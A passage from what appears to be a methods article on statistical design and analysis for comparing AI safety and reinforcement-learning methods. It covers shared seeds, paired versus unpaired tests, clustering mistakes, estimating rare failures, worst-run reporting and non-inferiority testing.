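To check the method, they trained one algorithm 200 times and repeatedly drew small sets of those runs. The 95% intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Adding games would not have fixed this, because resampling three runs underestimates the standard error within each game by a factor of √(2/3), and averaging over games leaves that factor unchanged. For a simple average over many tasks, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true value about 89% of the time with three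 runs per task and 94% with ten.

They recommend summarizing results with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all the scores, which gave the narrower intervals mentioned earlier. It drops the lowest and highest quarters, so a few games with enormous scores cannot dominate it as they can an ordinary mean.

To use these tools on paired runs, a researcher resamples the same seeds for both methods within each task, computes each method's summary, and takes the difference. The result applies only to the tasks in the benchmark, because the procedure resamples seeds but not tasks. Mathieu and colleagues say that how to correctly combine comparisons across Atari games is an open problem, since one method may win only on the easy games.

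The interquartile mean is a poor choice for safety costs. On eight tasks with five runs each, it discards the ten highest of the 40 costs. If one run in five produces a dangerous policy, all eight dangerous policies will be among those ten, and the method will look as safe as one that never fails. Costs on different tasks also need a common scale before they can be ranked together.

Another measure that Agarwal and colleagues propose, the *optimality gap*, is easier to adapt. It averages how far scores fall short of a target and gives no credit for exceeding it. The equivalent for safety is the average cost above the allowed limit, with policies inside the limit counted as zero. This keeps every dangerous run in the summary, and the stratified bootstrap works the same way on it.

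## When pairing misleads

Paired tests assume that the two runs in a pair share some sources of random variation and that different pairs share none. Pairing slightly reduces power if the runs in a pair have no such source in common. If different pairs do share one, the confidence interval is too narrow and false positives become more common. The scores alone may not show either problem.

### When the same seed gives different randomness

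*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes a simple way for shared seeds to fail. Suppose an epidemic simulation runs twice from the same seed, once without a vaccine and once with a placebo that has no effect. The two epidemics should be identical, but the second run draws an extra random number each time it checks whether the placebo has protected someone, so its later draws no longer line up with the first run's.

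The same idea can be used to check training code. If a researcher sets the weight of a new method's safety term to zero but leaves the rest of its code running, the result should match the baseline exactly. The driving study by Tetteh and Fleming happens to include such a check. The cost is always zero on the easiest level of its racing simulator, so PPO-Lagrangian has nothing to penalize and should behave like ordinary PPO. The two methods' final returns agree to two decimal places on all three seeds.

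Passing the check on one task does not guarantee synchronisation on another. Tetteh and Fleming repeated each of five runs with an identical configuration on the next level, which has 200 barriers. Returns differed by as much as 47% within a pair, and in four of the five pairs one run's cost was more than twice the other's at some point in training. The runs used a shared cluster with several GPU models, which may explain part of the difference.

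In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) measured the effect of each source of randomness separately. They trained a deep Q-network, which learns to predict the value of each possible action, to play the Atari game Breakout. Five runs gave identical results throughout training when each source had its own seeded generator and the graphics processor used deterministic arithmetic. They then let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each.

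| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of final score, % of mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Order of rounding on the graphics processor | 12 |
| Examples drawn for each update | 7 |
| Exploratory actions | 17 |
| Initial weights | 44 |
| Randomness in the game | 38 |

Rounding errors are about the smallest disturbance a run can have, but they still produced a 12% spread, although five runs give only a rough estimate of its size. Two safety methods differ by much more than a rounding error from their first update, so their runs will probably diverge at least as much, even when paired.

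The last row shows why paired runs must also share the environment's randomness. In that group, the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, at different moments in each run. The agents soon reached different states, so the same exploratory action at the same step no longer had the same effect. The group's low average score, 29 points compared with more than 100 in the other groups, also partly inflates the percentage.

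Tetteh and Fleming found that MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, draws new traffic at every reset regardless of the scenario's seed, so two policies tested on the "same" scenario may share a map but meet different vehicles. They also found that a simulator reused for several episodes carries over some of its state from one to the next. For testing, they held traffic constant and started a new simulator for each episode, and five repeated episodes then gave identical results. They kept random traffic during training. In Bullet Safety-Gym, requesting the same seed twice does not reproduce even the starting state, so they treated those episodes as unpaired.

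Repeating one method on the same seeds also shows how much pairing could help. If the scores from two such sets of runs have a correlation of r_A for method A and r_B for method B, the seed-level correlation ρ between the methods cannot exceed √(r_A × r_B). Tetteh and Fleming trained one version of their method twice on the hardest racing level, with the same five seeds each time. The correlation between the two sets is 0.74 for final training costs and −0.38 for average costs over the last ten epochs, but five seeds are too few to trust either figure.

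On MetaDrive's hard setting, two sets of runs of the same method shared four seeds, but their catastrophe rates still differed by 11.5 points. Two sets with unrelated seeds would typically differ by about 9 points, so sharing seeds seems to have done little to reduce the difference.

Buffalo and colleagues recommend *event-keyed* random numbers, each computed from the seed and a label for the event, such as "position of hazard 3 in episode 500". With separate streams, an extra draw still shifts all later draws in the same stream. Event keys prevent that as well.

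*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) aligned the random draws in disease simulations and found that this improved precision even with 10,000 simulated people. Alignment mattered less when the intervention had a large effect. No method of numbering draws helps with events that happen in only one of the two runs. In slides on their work, Nagarajan and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to gain power by combining paired tests with deterministic code.

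Failed synchronisation does not bias the comparison, because each arm's average remains a valid estimate, as Buffalo and colleagues point out.

### What pairing costs with few seeds

A paired t-test on n pairs estimates the standard deviation from n differences, which gives it n − 1 degrees of freedom. An unpaired test on the same number of runs has 2n − 2. Fewer degrees of freedom mean a larger multiplier t, so the correlation has to be high enough to make up for it. If both methods have standard deviation σ, the half-widths of the two intervals are

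paired: t₍ₙ₋₁₎ × σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

unpaired: t₍₂ₙ₋₂₎ × σ√(2/n)

Setting them equal gives the break-even correlation:

ρ = 1 − (t₍₂ₙ₋₂₎ / t₍ₙ₋₁₎)²

With three pairs, this is 1 − (2.776/4.303)², or 0.58. The last column of the table gives the correlation at which the two designs have equal power to detect a standardised effect of 1. This correlation is lower because the paired interval's width varies more between experiments and is sometimes narrow by chance.

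| Pairs | t, paired | t, unpaired | Break-even ρ for the interval | Break-even ρ for power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Public health researchers met this problem in trials that assign whole communities to a programme, because such trials are too expensive to include many communities. In *The effect of matching on the power of randomized community intervention studies*, Martin, Diehr and colleagues (1993) warn that matching similar communities improves power only in certain circumstances. In a companion paper, *Breaking the Matches in a Paired T-Test for Community Interventions*, Diehr, Martin and colleagues (1993) used simulations to study trials with fewer than ten pairs. They found that an unmatched design has the most power when nobody knows which characteristics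 to match on. Researchers who prefer to match can still gain power by "breaking the matches", or analysing the matched data with an unpaired test.

For training runs, breaking the matches adds at most a little power and can greatly reduce it. The next table compares the paired and unpaired tests on the same five pairs of runs, with a true effect of 1.

| True ρ | Power, paired test | Power, unpaired test | False positives, unpaired test |
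|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 19% | 31% | 8% |
| 0 | 23% | 29% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 27% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 25% | 1% |

The paired test has 6 percentage points less power than the unpaired test when the seeds are unrelated, but 15 points more when the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of −0.3, the unpaired test's advantage comes only from its excess false positives. For five shared seeds, the paired test is the better choice unless a researcher has good reason to expect a correlation near zero.

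Pairing only a few runs can be worse than pairing none. *Power in pairs*, a study of tests for differences in gene expression, found that power fell slightly in some cases when only about 5% of subjects had paired samples. The analysis had to estimate an extra quantity for each paired subject, but there were too few pairs to provide much information in return. A group that reuses a large set of baseline runs and matches only one or two seeds could lose power for the same reason.

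A researcher can check whether common random numbers helped by comparing the variance of the paired differences with the sum of the two arms' variances, which is what the variance of the differences would be with unrelated seeds. This contradicts a textbook claim, cited in *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), that the only way to find out is to repeat the experiment without common random numbers. With a handful of pairs, the comparison is very imprecise.

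### When a seed helps one method and hurts the other

Pairing is worse than using separate seeds when the correlation is negative, as Sharma acknowledges, because the covariance then adds to the variance of the difference. With five pairs and an effect of 1, the power is 19% at a correlation of −0.3, compared with 29% for separate seeds.

Pairing can mislead when two methods respond to the same luck in opposite directions. Suppose a seed's exploration noise makes a robot hit many hazards early in training. One method might learn from those collisions and end up safer than usual, while another might never recover and end up more dangerous. Sharing the seed would then push their scores apart.

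The driving study's published per-seed results show how hard it is to tell whether this is happening. Across shared seeds, the catastrophe rates of PPO-Lagrangian and the CLIP method have a correlation of −0.07 on the easy setting (three seeds), −0.59 on medium (five seeds) and −0.29 on hard (ten seeds). Even with ten seeds, the 95% interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.42, so the true correlation could well be zero.

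Seed 789 strongly influences the correlation. On that seed, PPO-Lagrangian had unusually low catastrophe rates of 6% on medium and 14% on hard, while the CLIP method's rate was 40% on both. Without the seed, the correlation rises from −0.59 to 0.61 on medium and from −0.29 to 0.15 on hard. This is not a reason to drop the seed, but a correlation that depends so heavily on one pair is no basis for planning the next experiment.

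A paired test remains valid when the correlation is negative, because the differences already include the extra variance. If a reasonably large pilot shows a clearly negative correlation, the main experiment should use separate seeds for each method.

### Reusing the same few seeds

Many projects use the same few seeds in every experiment. Tetteh and Fleming used 42, 123 and 456 for most of their experiments and added more seeds on MetaDrive's medium and hard settings. Reusing seeds makes runs easier to reproduce, but it also makes many conclusions depend on the luck of the same three seeds.

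Their tests of different CLIP prompts show the risk. Each set of prompts describes safe and dangerous driving in different words, and the table gives each set's reduction in catastrophe rate on the hard setting compared with PPO-Lagrangian.

| Prompts | Reduction, seeds 42, 123 and 456 | Reduction, all ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Generic | 5.3 points | 9.4 points |
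| Specific to the action | 7.3 points | 11.2 points |

With three seeds, the default prompts look more than twice as good as either alternative, but with ten seeds the three sets are within 3 points of one another. All three comparisons share baseline runs, so an unlucky baseline makes every set of prompts look better. On seed 456, PPO-Lagrangian had a catastrophe rate of 60%, the highest of its ten seeds. With only seeds 42 and 123, the default prompts' reduction would have been 7 points.

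Tuning a method on the seeds used to test it biases the comparison in that method's favor. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings of method B on three seeds and reports the best, but tries only one setting of method A. If all eleven versions are equally safe and each has a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, each three-seed average has a standard error of 5.8 points. The best of ten such averages is, on average, 1.54 standard errors better than the true value, so B will look about 9 points safer than A on average. Testing both methods on the same seeds doesn't remove this bias, because B had ten chances to benefit from those seeds and A had only one.

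Pairing removes only part of this bias. If all the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, B's false advantage falls from 9 to about 6 points. Unlike running more test episodes on the same policies, using new seeds would remove the bias, because the chosen setting has no special advantage on them.

Discarding bad runs has a similar effect. Someone who trains ten policies and reports the safest five will, on average, make the method look about 7 points safer than it is.

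Bouthillier and colleagues describe the same bias in supervised learning, where settings can suit one random draw but not most others. The ideal remedy is to repeat the search for settings with every run. On their tasks, doing this 100 times took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for searching once and then training 100 times. Few groups have enough compute to repeat the search for every safety training run.

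An approach that takes less compute is to tune both methods with equal effort on one set of seeds, fix the settings, and then test on new seeds. The researcher should set the number of test seeds in advance and report the result for every one. This removes the bias that comes from testing on the tuning seeds. All the runs still depend on the chance outcome of a single tuning search, so the result strictly applies only to the chosen settings.

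### Testing every policy on the same episodes

Pairs that all face the same test episodes are not independent. If the hazard layouts in those episodes happen to suit method B, they will bias the comparison toward B in every pair, no matter how many policies the researcher trains.

Statisticians call this a *crossed* design, because every pair of policies meets every layout. Write the difference between the two methods for pair i on layout j as

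dᵢⱼ = Δ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where Δ is the true average difference, uᵢ is the luck of the training seed, vⱼ is how much layout j favours one method, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. With n pairs and m layouts, the variance of the mean difference is

σ_u²/n + σ_v²/m + σ_e²/(nm)

Adding pairs shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. A paired t-test on the n averages misses the middle term completely, because a layout's effect on the comparison is the same for every pair and so adds no variation between pairs.

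In the next table, the standard deviations are 7 points for training seeds, 20 for layouts and 50 for all other variation, and each policy drives 50 layouts. The false positive rates are for two methods that are equally safe on average over all possible layouts.

| Pairs | Standard error the t-test uses | True standard error, same 50 layouts for all pairs | False positive rate | True standard error, new 50 layouts for each pair |
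|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 points | 5.3 points | 8% | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 21% | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 1.0 points | 3.0 points | 51% | 1.0 points |

The problem is small with five pairs but severe with 100. If all the pairs use those 50 layouts, the true standard error can't fall below 2.8 points, however many pairs there are. Giving each pair its own 50 layouts solves the problem without any extra test episodes. The same applies to language models, where the layouts are prompts and the middle term is the noise from the choice of prompts. But researchers usually have a fixed set of prompts, so they need an analysis that allows for the crossed design.

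If an experiment has already used one set of layouts, the researcher can estimate the missing term from the table of differences. Let s_pair be the standard deviation of the n pair averages, s_layout that of the m layout averages, and s_e that of what remains after subtracting both effects. The squared standard error is then approximately

s_pair²/n + s_layout²/m − s_e²/(nm)

The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms each include the leftover noise. If the claim is only about these 50 layouts, as with a score on a fixed benchmark, the ordinary paired standard error is correct.

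Tetteh and Fleming tested every MetaDrive policy on each setting with the same 50 evaluation seeds, 10000 to 10049. Their intervals account for training seeds but not for the choice of scenarios. The simulator divides each seed by the size of the scenario pool and uses the remainder, so seed 10000 produces scenario 0, even though the number appears to lie outside the 10,000 training scenarios. The policies may therefore have trained on some of these scenarios, and the results do not show how they would drive on new ones.

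### Matching the analysis to the design

Even a well-designed paired experiment can give too many false positives if the software treats the two runs of a pair as independent. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2021), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, found this mistake throughout a set of economics field experiments. Researchers had matched units such as villages in pairs and randomly chosen one of each pair to receive a programme. In a comparison of AI safety methods, a village corresponds to a training run, its inhabitants to test episodes, and a pair of villages to two runs that share a seed.

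The researchers usually fitted a regression with pair fixed effects, which give each pair its own baseline. They clustered the standard errors by village, which allows for similarities among people in one village but treats the two villages of a pair as independent. Of the nine paired experiments in the survey, eight clustered this way, one did not cluster, and none clustered by pair.

When all villages are the same size, clustering by village gives exactly half the estimated variance that clustering by pair gives. Once the regression has removed a pair's average, the two villages' deviations are equal and opposite. If one is 3 points above the prediction, the other is 3 points below, so the second adds no information. Clustering by village treats the two deviations as independent. With many pairs and no true effect, a test at the 0.05 threshold then gives a false positive 16.5% of the time.

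De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar reanalysed 372 regressions with pair fixed effects, of which 162 had originally found significant effects. Only 109 remained significant when the standard errors were clustered by pair. Clustering had the opposite effect in 54 regressions without pair fixed effects, where it raised the number of significant results from 31 to 36, because ignoring a positive correlation within pairs makes the standard error too large.

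The same mistake is easy to make with a spreadsheet that has one row per test episode. In the previous section's example with six shared seeds, the difference was 10 points, with a standard error of 3.5. A regression with pair fixed effects and errors clustered by run would give a standard error of about 2.5 or less. The simplest remedy is to average each run's episodes and apply a paired t-test to the six differences. A regression with one row per run and a fixed effect for each pair gives the same answer, because the usual degrees-of-freedom correction doubles the variance, which cancels the underestimate.

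For larger regressions, clustering by pair is correct if there are enough pairs. In simulations based on one field experiment, the usual normal approximation worked with as few as 20 pairs. Clustering by unit also produces too many false positives when more than two runs share a seed. The false positive rate was 8.0% with groups of five units and 6.6% with groups of ten.

Researchers must choose between a paired and an unpaired test before they see the results. *Chapter 23 Comparing Means/Quantities using Two Paired Samples*, from a statistics course, quotes a textbook's rule that researchers must decide whether data are paired by looking at how they collected them. If a researcher runs both tests and reports the smaller p-value, equal methods are more likely to look different. When the seeds are unrelated, each test alone has a false positive rate of 5%, but reporting the smaller p-value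 raises the rate to about 7% with five pairs and 8% with three.

The driving study's results on the hard setting could tempt a researcher to choose the test with the smallest p-value. Welch's unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.03 for the difference in catastrophe rate, while a paired t-test on the same ten seeds gives 0.06 and a sign-flip test gives 0.07. Tetteh and Fleming's bootstrap also treated the two arms as independent, which is reasonable if sharing a seed number had no real effect on the runs. If the negative correlation between the arms is real, the paired result is the right one, but ten seeds are too few to tell which is the case.

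They were also inconsistent in two comparisons on the racing simulator, each with three shared seeds per method, using an unpaired permutation test for one and a sign-flip test for the other. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05 for the first test and 0.125 for the second, so only the permutation test could reach the usual threshold. Neither result was significant, so the inconsistency did no harm here.

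Using a preliminary test to choose the main test is a subtler version of the same problem. In *Breaking the Matches*, Diehr and colleagues discuss a strategy in which the analyst ignores the pairing only if matching "didn't work". With five pairs, the observed correlation is too uncertain to show whether matching worked, and it comes from the same data as the main result.

Diehr, Lystig and colleagues (1997), in *Pooling Community Data for Community Interventions*, simulated a related procedure with two to four communities per group. It tests whether communities differ and, if they do not differ significantly, counts individual people as independent. The equivalent in AI research would be to count episodes as independent whenever a few training runs seem to agree. The procedure improved power somewhat when the true variation between communities was known to be small. Diehr and colleagues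 still advised against it, partly because little information was available on how much communities really vary.

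## Rare failures and claims that nothing got worse

The violation rates in the running example, 20% and 30%, are high enough for failures to appear in any reasonable test. A method close to deployment should fail much less often, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand episodes, and one or two bad training runs may produce most of those failures. Every episode gives some information about average reward, but when failures are rare, nearly all the information about safety comes from the few episodes that fail.

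### Counting rare failures

Let p_A and p_B be the failure rates of two methods. With independent episodes, the number needed per arm for 80% power is

n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

The table shows what it takes to detect that one method halves the other's failure rate.

| Failure rates | Independent episodes per arm | Expected failures in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 15% | 118 | 35 and 18 |
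| 10% and 5% | 432 | 43 and 22 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

The number of failures needed hardly changes once failures are rare. The experiment needs enough episodes to produce roughly 47 failures in one arm and 24 in the other, or about 47/p episodes per arm, where p is the higher failure rate.

Episodes that share a trained policy are not independent, so the design effect raises these numbers. Suppose the true failure rates of a method's policies have a standard deviation of half their mean, which is 0.5 percentage points for a method that averages 1% and 0.25 percentage points for one that averages 0.5%. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the comparison takes about 16 policies per method, or 16,000 episodes per arm. Even with unlimited episodes per policy, it would take 11 policies per method.

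Testing both policies on the same layouts usually saves little. Suppose policies A and B fail only on hard layouts, which make up a tenth of the total. A fails 10% of the time on those, and B fails 5% of the time. Even though the layouts differ greatly in difficulty, both policies fail together on only one layout in 2,000, so pairing only lowers the requirement from about 4,700 layouts to 4,400. More than 4,300 of those pairs are shared successes, which don't affect the result of McNemar's test, and only about 60 are disagreements. Pairing would help far more if the layout fully determined whether each policy failed. If A always failed on the same 1% of layouts and B always failed on half of those, about 1,600 layouts would be enough.

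Shared training seeds have the same limitation. If both methods have no failures on nine of ten seeds, only one difference is non-zero, so a sign-flip test gives a p-value of 1.

### What zero failures can establish

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

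This approximation is called the *rule of three*. Observing no failures in 300 independent episodes is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now require it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. The limit is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.

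*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the approximation to samples above 30, but the full expression works for any size. Replacing 0.05 with another value changes the confidence level, an option *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes as useful for small early trials. If ten training runs produce no unsafe policy, the 95% upper limit on the share of the method's runs that would produce one is 26%. With three runs, the limit is 63%. Both limits depend on the number of training runs, so more test episodes would not lower them.

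The calculation also assumes that the test detects every failure. If a judge model detects only half of the harmful answers, 300 answers without a detected failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 2%.

Zero failures with one method may not be enough to establish a difference from another. With 300 independent episodes per method, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06 for zero failures against five and 0.03 for zero against six.

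### Confidence intervals near zero

The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the sample size. It relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when there are few failures. With no failures, the interval has zero width, as if the researcher knew the rate exactly.

| Method | 95% interval, 0 failures in 300 | 95% interval, 1 failure in 100 |
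|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.3% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 1.2% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.2% | 0.2% to 5.4% |

The Wilson interval contains every rate that a normal-based test would not reject when the test computes the standard error from the proposed rate instead of the observed one. The exact interval uses binomial probabilities directly. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely and updates it on the data. After zero failures, the Bayesian interval's lower end is still slightly above zero, so a one-sided upper limit is a better summary.

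Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated language-model tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate and test size. The normal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals had similar problems. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had about the right coverage, while exact intervals were wider than necessary.

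Most of those simulated rates were far from zero, so the result understates the problem for rare failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, a 100-episode test has no failures 37% of the time, and the normal interval then misses the true rate. Its coverage is 63%, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval and 98% for the exact interval. The Wilson interval misses when a sample has unusually many failures, so its errors make the tested method look more dangerous than it is.

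Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact ones are too cautious, though a little extra caution does no harm when the claim is that a failure rate is low. Miller recommends normal-based standard errors instead. Both approaches work with thousands of questions and moderate rates, so the choice matters mainly for small tests and extreme rates. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, only a Bayesian model of the grouping had the right coverage. The Wilson and exact formulas are also unsuitable for episodes pooled across several trained policies, because episodes from the same policy are related.

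### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A language model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will pass most tests, but it will fail often if millions of people use it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 openly harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A Qwen model also answered 1.6% harmfully in the first test, and reached 64% in the second.

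The judge's errors may account for some of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer on 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample k answers from the copy, then weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it:

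estimated harm rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the copy. A harmful answer that the copy is 1,000 times more likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples from the copy, the method can estimate failure rates near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

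This method requires access to the model's activations and probabilities, and a judge that is reliable on very rare events. The copy must also be able to write every harmful answer that the original could. If the copy rarely produces some kind of harm, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show the error. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples would contain about one failure, so the check is weak for rarer failures.

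*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model, so it needs no unsafe copy. While the model is still writing its answers, the method shifts the sampling budget towards partial answers that look informative. The gain presumably depends on harmful answers showing early signs of harm.

Both methods estimate risk for a given request, but users may also send requests that nobody tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each test request produces the behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. They extend the line to forecast the probability of the behaviour on the worst request in a much larger set.

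The method used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the probability of harmful output on the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was equivalent to a factor of 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which would be false if attackers adapted to the model. It also assumes that ten requests are enough to show the shape of the tail. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which may differ from the probability of a useful harmful answer.

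*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also studies trained language models, but searches their internal activations for rare events because text is discrete and hard to search directly. All these methods measure one trained model at a time, so they do not replace extra training runs.

### When a few runs do most of the harm

A method's average failure rate can be misleading when its runs differ greatly. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight methods with the same ten seeds and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes. In one task, a simulated vehicle tries to follow a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but its lane ends at 1.8 metres, so following the path exactly is unsafe.

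Their own method, PS2-RL, adds a final layer that corrects any action that would leave a backup controller unable to bring the vehicle to safety. The table compares it with four of the other methods. An episode is safe if the vehicle never breaks a limit. The last column shows how closely the vehicle kept to the path, measured sideways.

| Method | Safe episodes, all runs | Interquartile mean of runs | Worst run | Largest lane violation | Sideways error |
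|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 m | 0.53 m |
| Large penalty for unsafe states | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 m | 1.11 m |
| MPS, which switches to a recovery policy | 97.8% | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.67 m | 0.68 m |
| CPO, a constrained method | 64.2% | 73.7% | 0% | 76.9 m | 2.51 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian, a constrained method | 30.0% | 16.7% | 0% | 1.03 m | 0.52 m |

CPO's interquartile mean is nearly ten points better than its overall average because it leaves out the worst runs. At least one CPO policy never completed a safe episode. Violation size was even more uneven across runs. The largest violation in each episode, averaged over each policy's episodes, had a mean of 7.0 metres across the ten runs and a standard deviation of 13.7. Since these values cannot be negative, a single run must account for at least 44% of their total.

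The worst MPS run is one point below the MPS average, only slightly more than test noise would produce among ten equally safe policies. The overall failure rate of 2.2% therefore describes each MPS policy fairly well, whereas CPO's 36% is an average over fairly safe policies and useless ones.

The more runs an arm has, the worse its worst run is likely to be. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 27% with three runs and 88% with 20. Researchers should therefore compare worst runs only between arms with the same number of runs.

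A less erratic measure is the average of the worst outcomes, known in finance as *conditional value at risk*. Suppose eight of a method's ten policies fail in 0.5% of episodes and the other two fail in 10% and 20%. The average failure rate is 3.4%, but the worst fifth of policies average 15%. If another method's policies all fail in 4% of episodes, its overall average is slightly worse, but its worst fifth average only 4%. With ten runs, this measure is imprecise because the worst fifth is only two policies. Bootstrapping does not solve this, because a resample can never contain a policy worse than the worst one observed.

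A mathematical proof supports PS2-RL's perfect record, but it applies to the simulated dynamics and only while the final layer is active. When Yun and colleagues switched the layer off in a second task, in which a quadrotor flies a loop beneath a ceiling, the policy hit the ceiling limit in all 1,000 episodes. The large-penalty method also had no failures on the driving task, but it has no such proof. On the quadrotor task, it failed in about 0.1% of episodes, never by more than 4 millimetres. Reporting the size of the violations shows that these were much smaller than CPO's, which reached 2.4 metres.

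Researchers should also report performance alongside safety. SAC-Lagrangian followed the driving path as closely as PS2-RL but was safe in only 30% of episodes. The large-penalty method was as safe as PS2-RL but had twice the sideways error. Separate averages for safety and performance can still hide that some runs are safe while others perform well. Plotting each run's cost against its reward, or counting the runs that meet both a safety limit and a minimum reward, would reveal this, as well as policies that look safe because they barely move.

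### Showing that nothing got worse

Safety papers often claim that a new method has no effect on capability, or that a cheaper method is just as safe. A non-significant result is poor evidence for either claim, because a small enough experiment will show no significant difference between almost any two methods.

Medical researchers have long made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67% of them, researchers claimed equivalence after a nonsignificant test for a difference. The practice seems no better in AI. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that researchers had never stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

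That largest negligible difference is the *margin*, m. A *non-inferiority test* asks whether the new method is worse by less than m. An *equivalence test* asks whether the difference is smaller than m in both directions. The standard procedure for equivalence is two one-sided tests, which require

(d̄ + m)/SE > t and (d̄ − m)/SE < −t

where d̄ is the observed difference, SE is its standard error, and t is the one-sided 5% value from the t-distribution. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. For non-inferiority, only the end of the interval on the harmful side matters.

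Suppose a new method makes a model more helpful, and a researcher wants to show that violations have not risen by more than 5 points. The standard deviation across runs is 10 points, as in the running example. If the two methods are equally safe, 80% power requires the following numbers of runs.

| Claim and test | Separate seeds, runs per arm | Shared seeds, ρ = 0.5 | Shared seeds, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
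| At most 5 points worse, one-sided 5% | 51 | 27 pairs | 12 pairs |
| At most 5 points worse, one-sided 2.5% | 64 | 34 pairs | 15 pairs |
| Within 5 points either way, two one-sided 5% tests | 70 | 36 pairs | 16 pairs |

An ordinary two-sided test also needs the 64 runs in the middle row to detect a 5-point difference. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018) explain in *Superiority and non-inferiority* that non-inferiority trials need not be much larger than superiority trials, because the two problems are symmetrical. With five runs per arm and a sample standard deviation of 10 points, the 90% interval extends about 12 points on each side of the estimated difference, so the experiment could not establish equivalence within 5 points even if the two averages were identical.

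The number of runs needed also depends on the true difference. If the new method is really 2 points worse, the one-sided 5% test needs about 138 runs per arm, because it must distinguish a 2-point drop from a 5-point drop. If the new method is 10 points better, seven runs are enough.

Small experiments can support a claim that methods perform equally well when results barely vary between runs. In the DACE study, for example, three runs per method are enough to show that compliance with harmless requests differed between methods by at most about 0.7 points.

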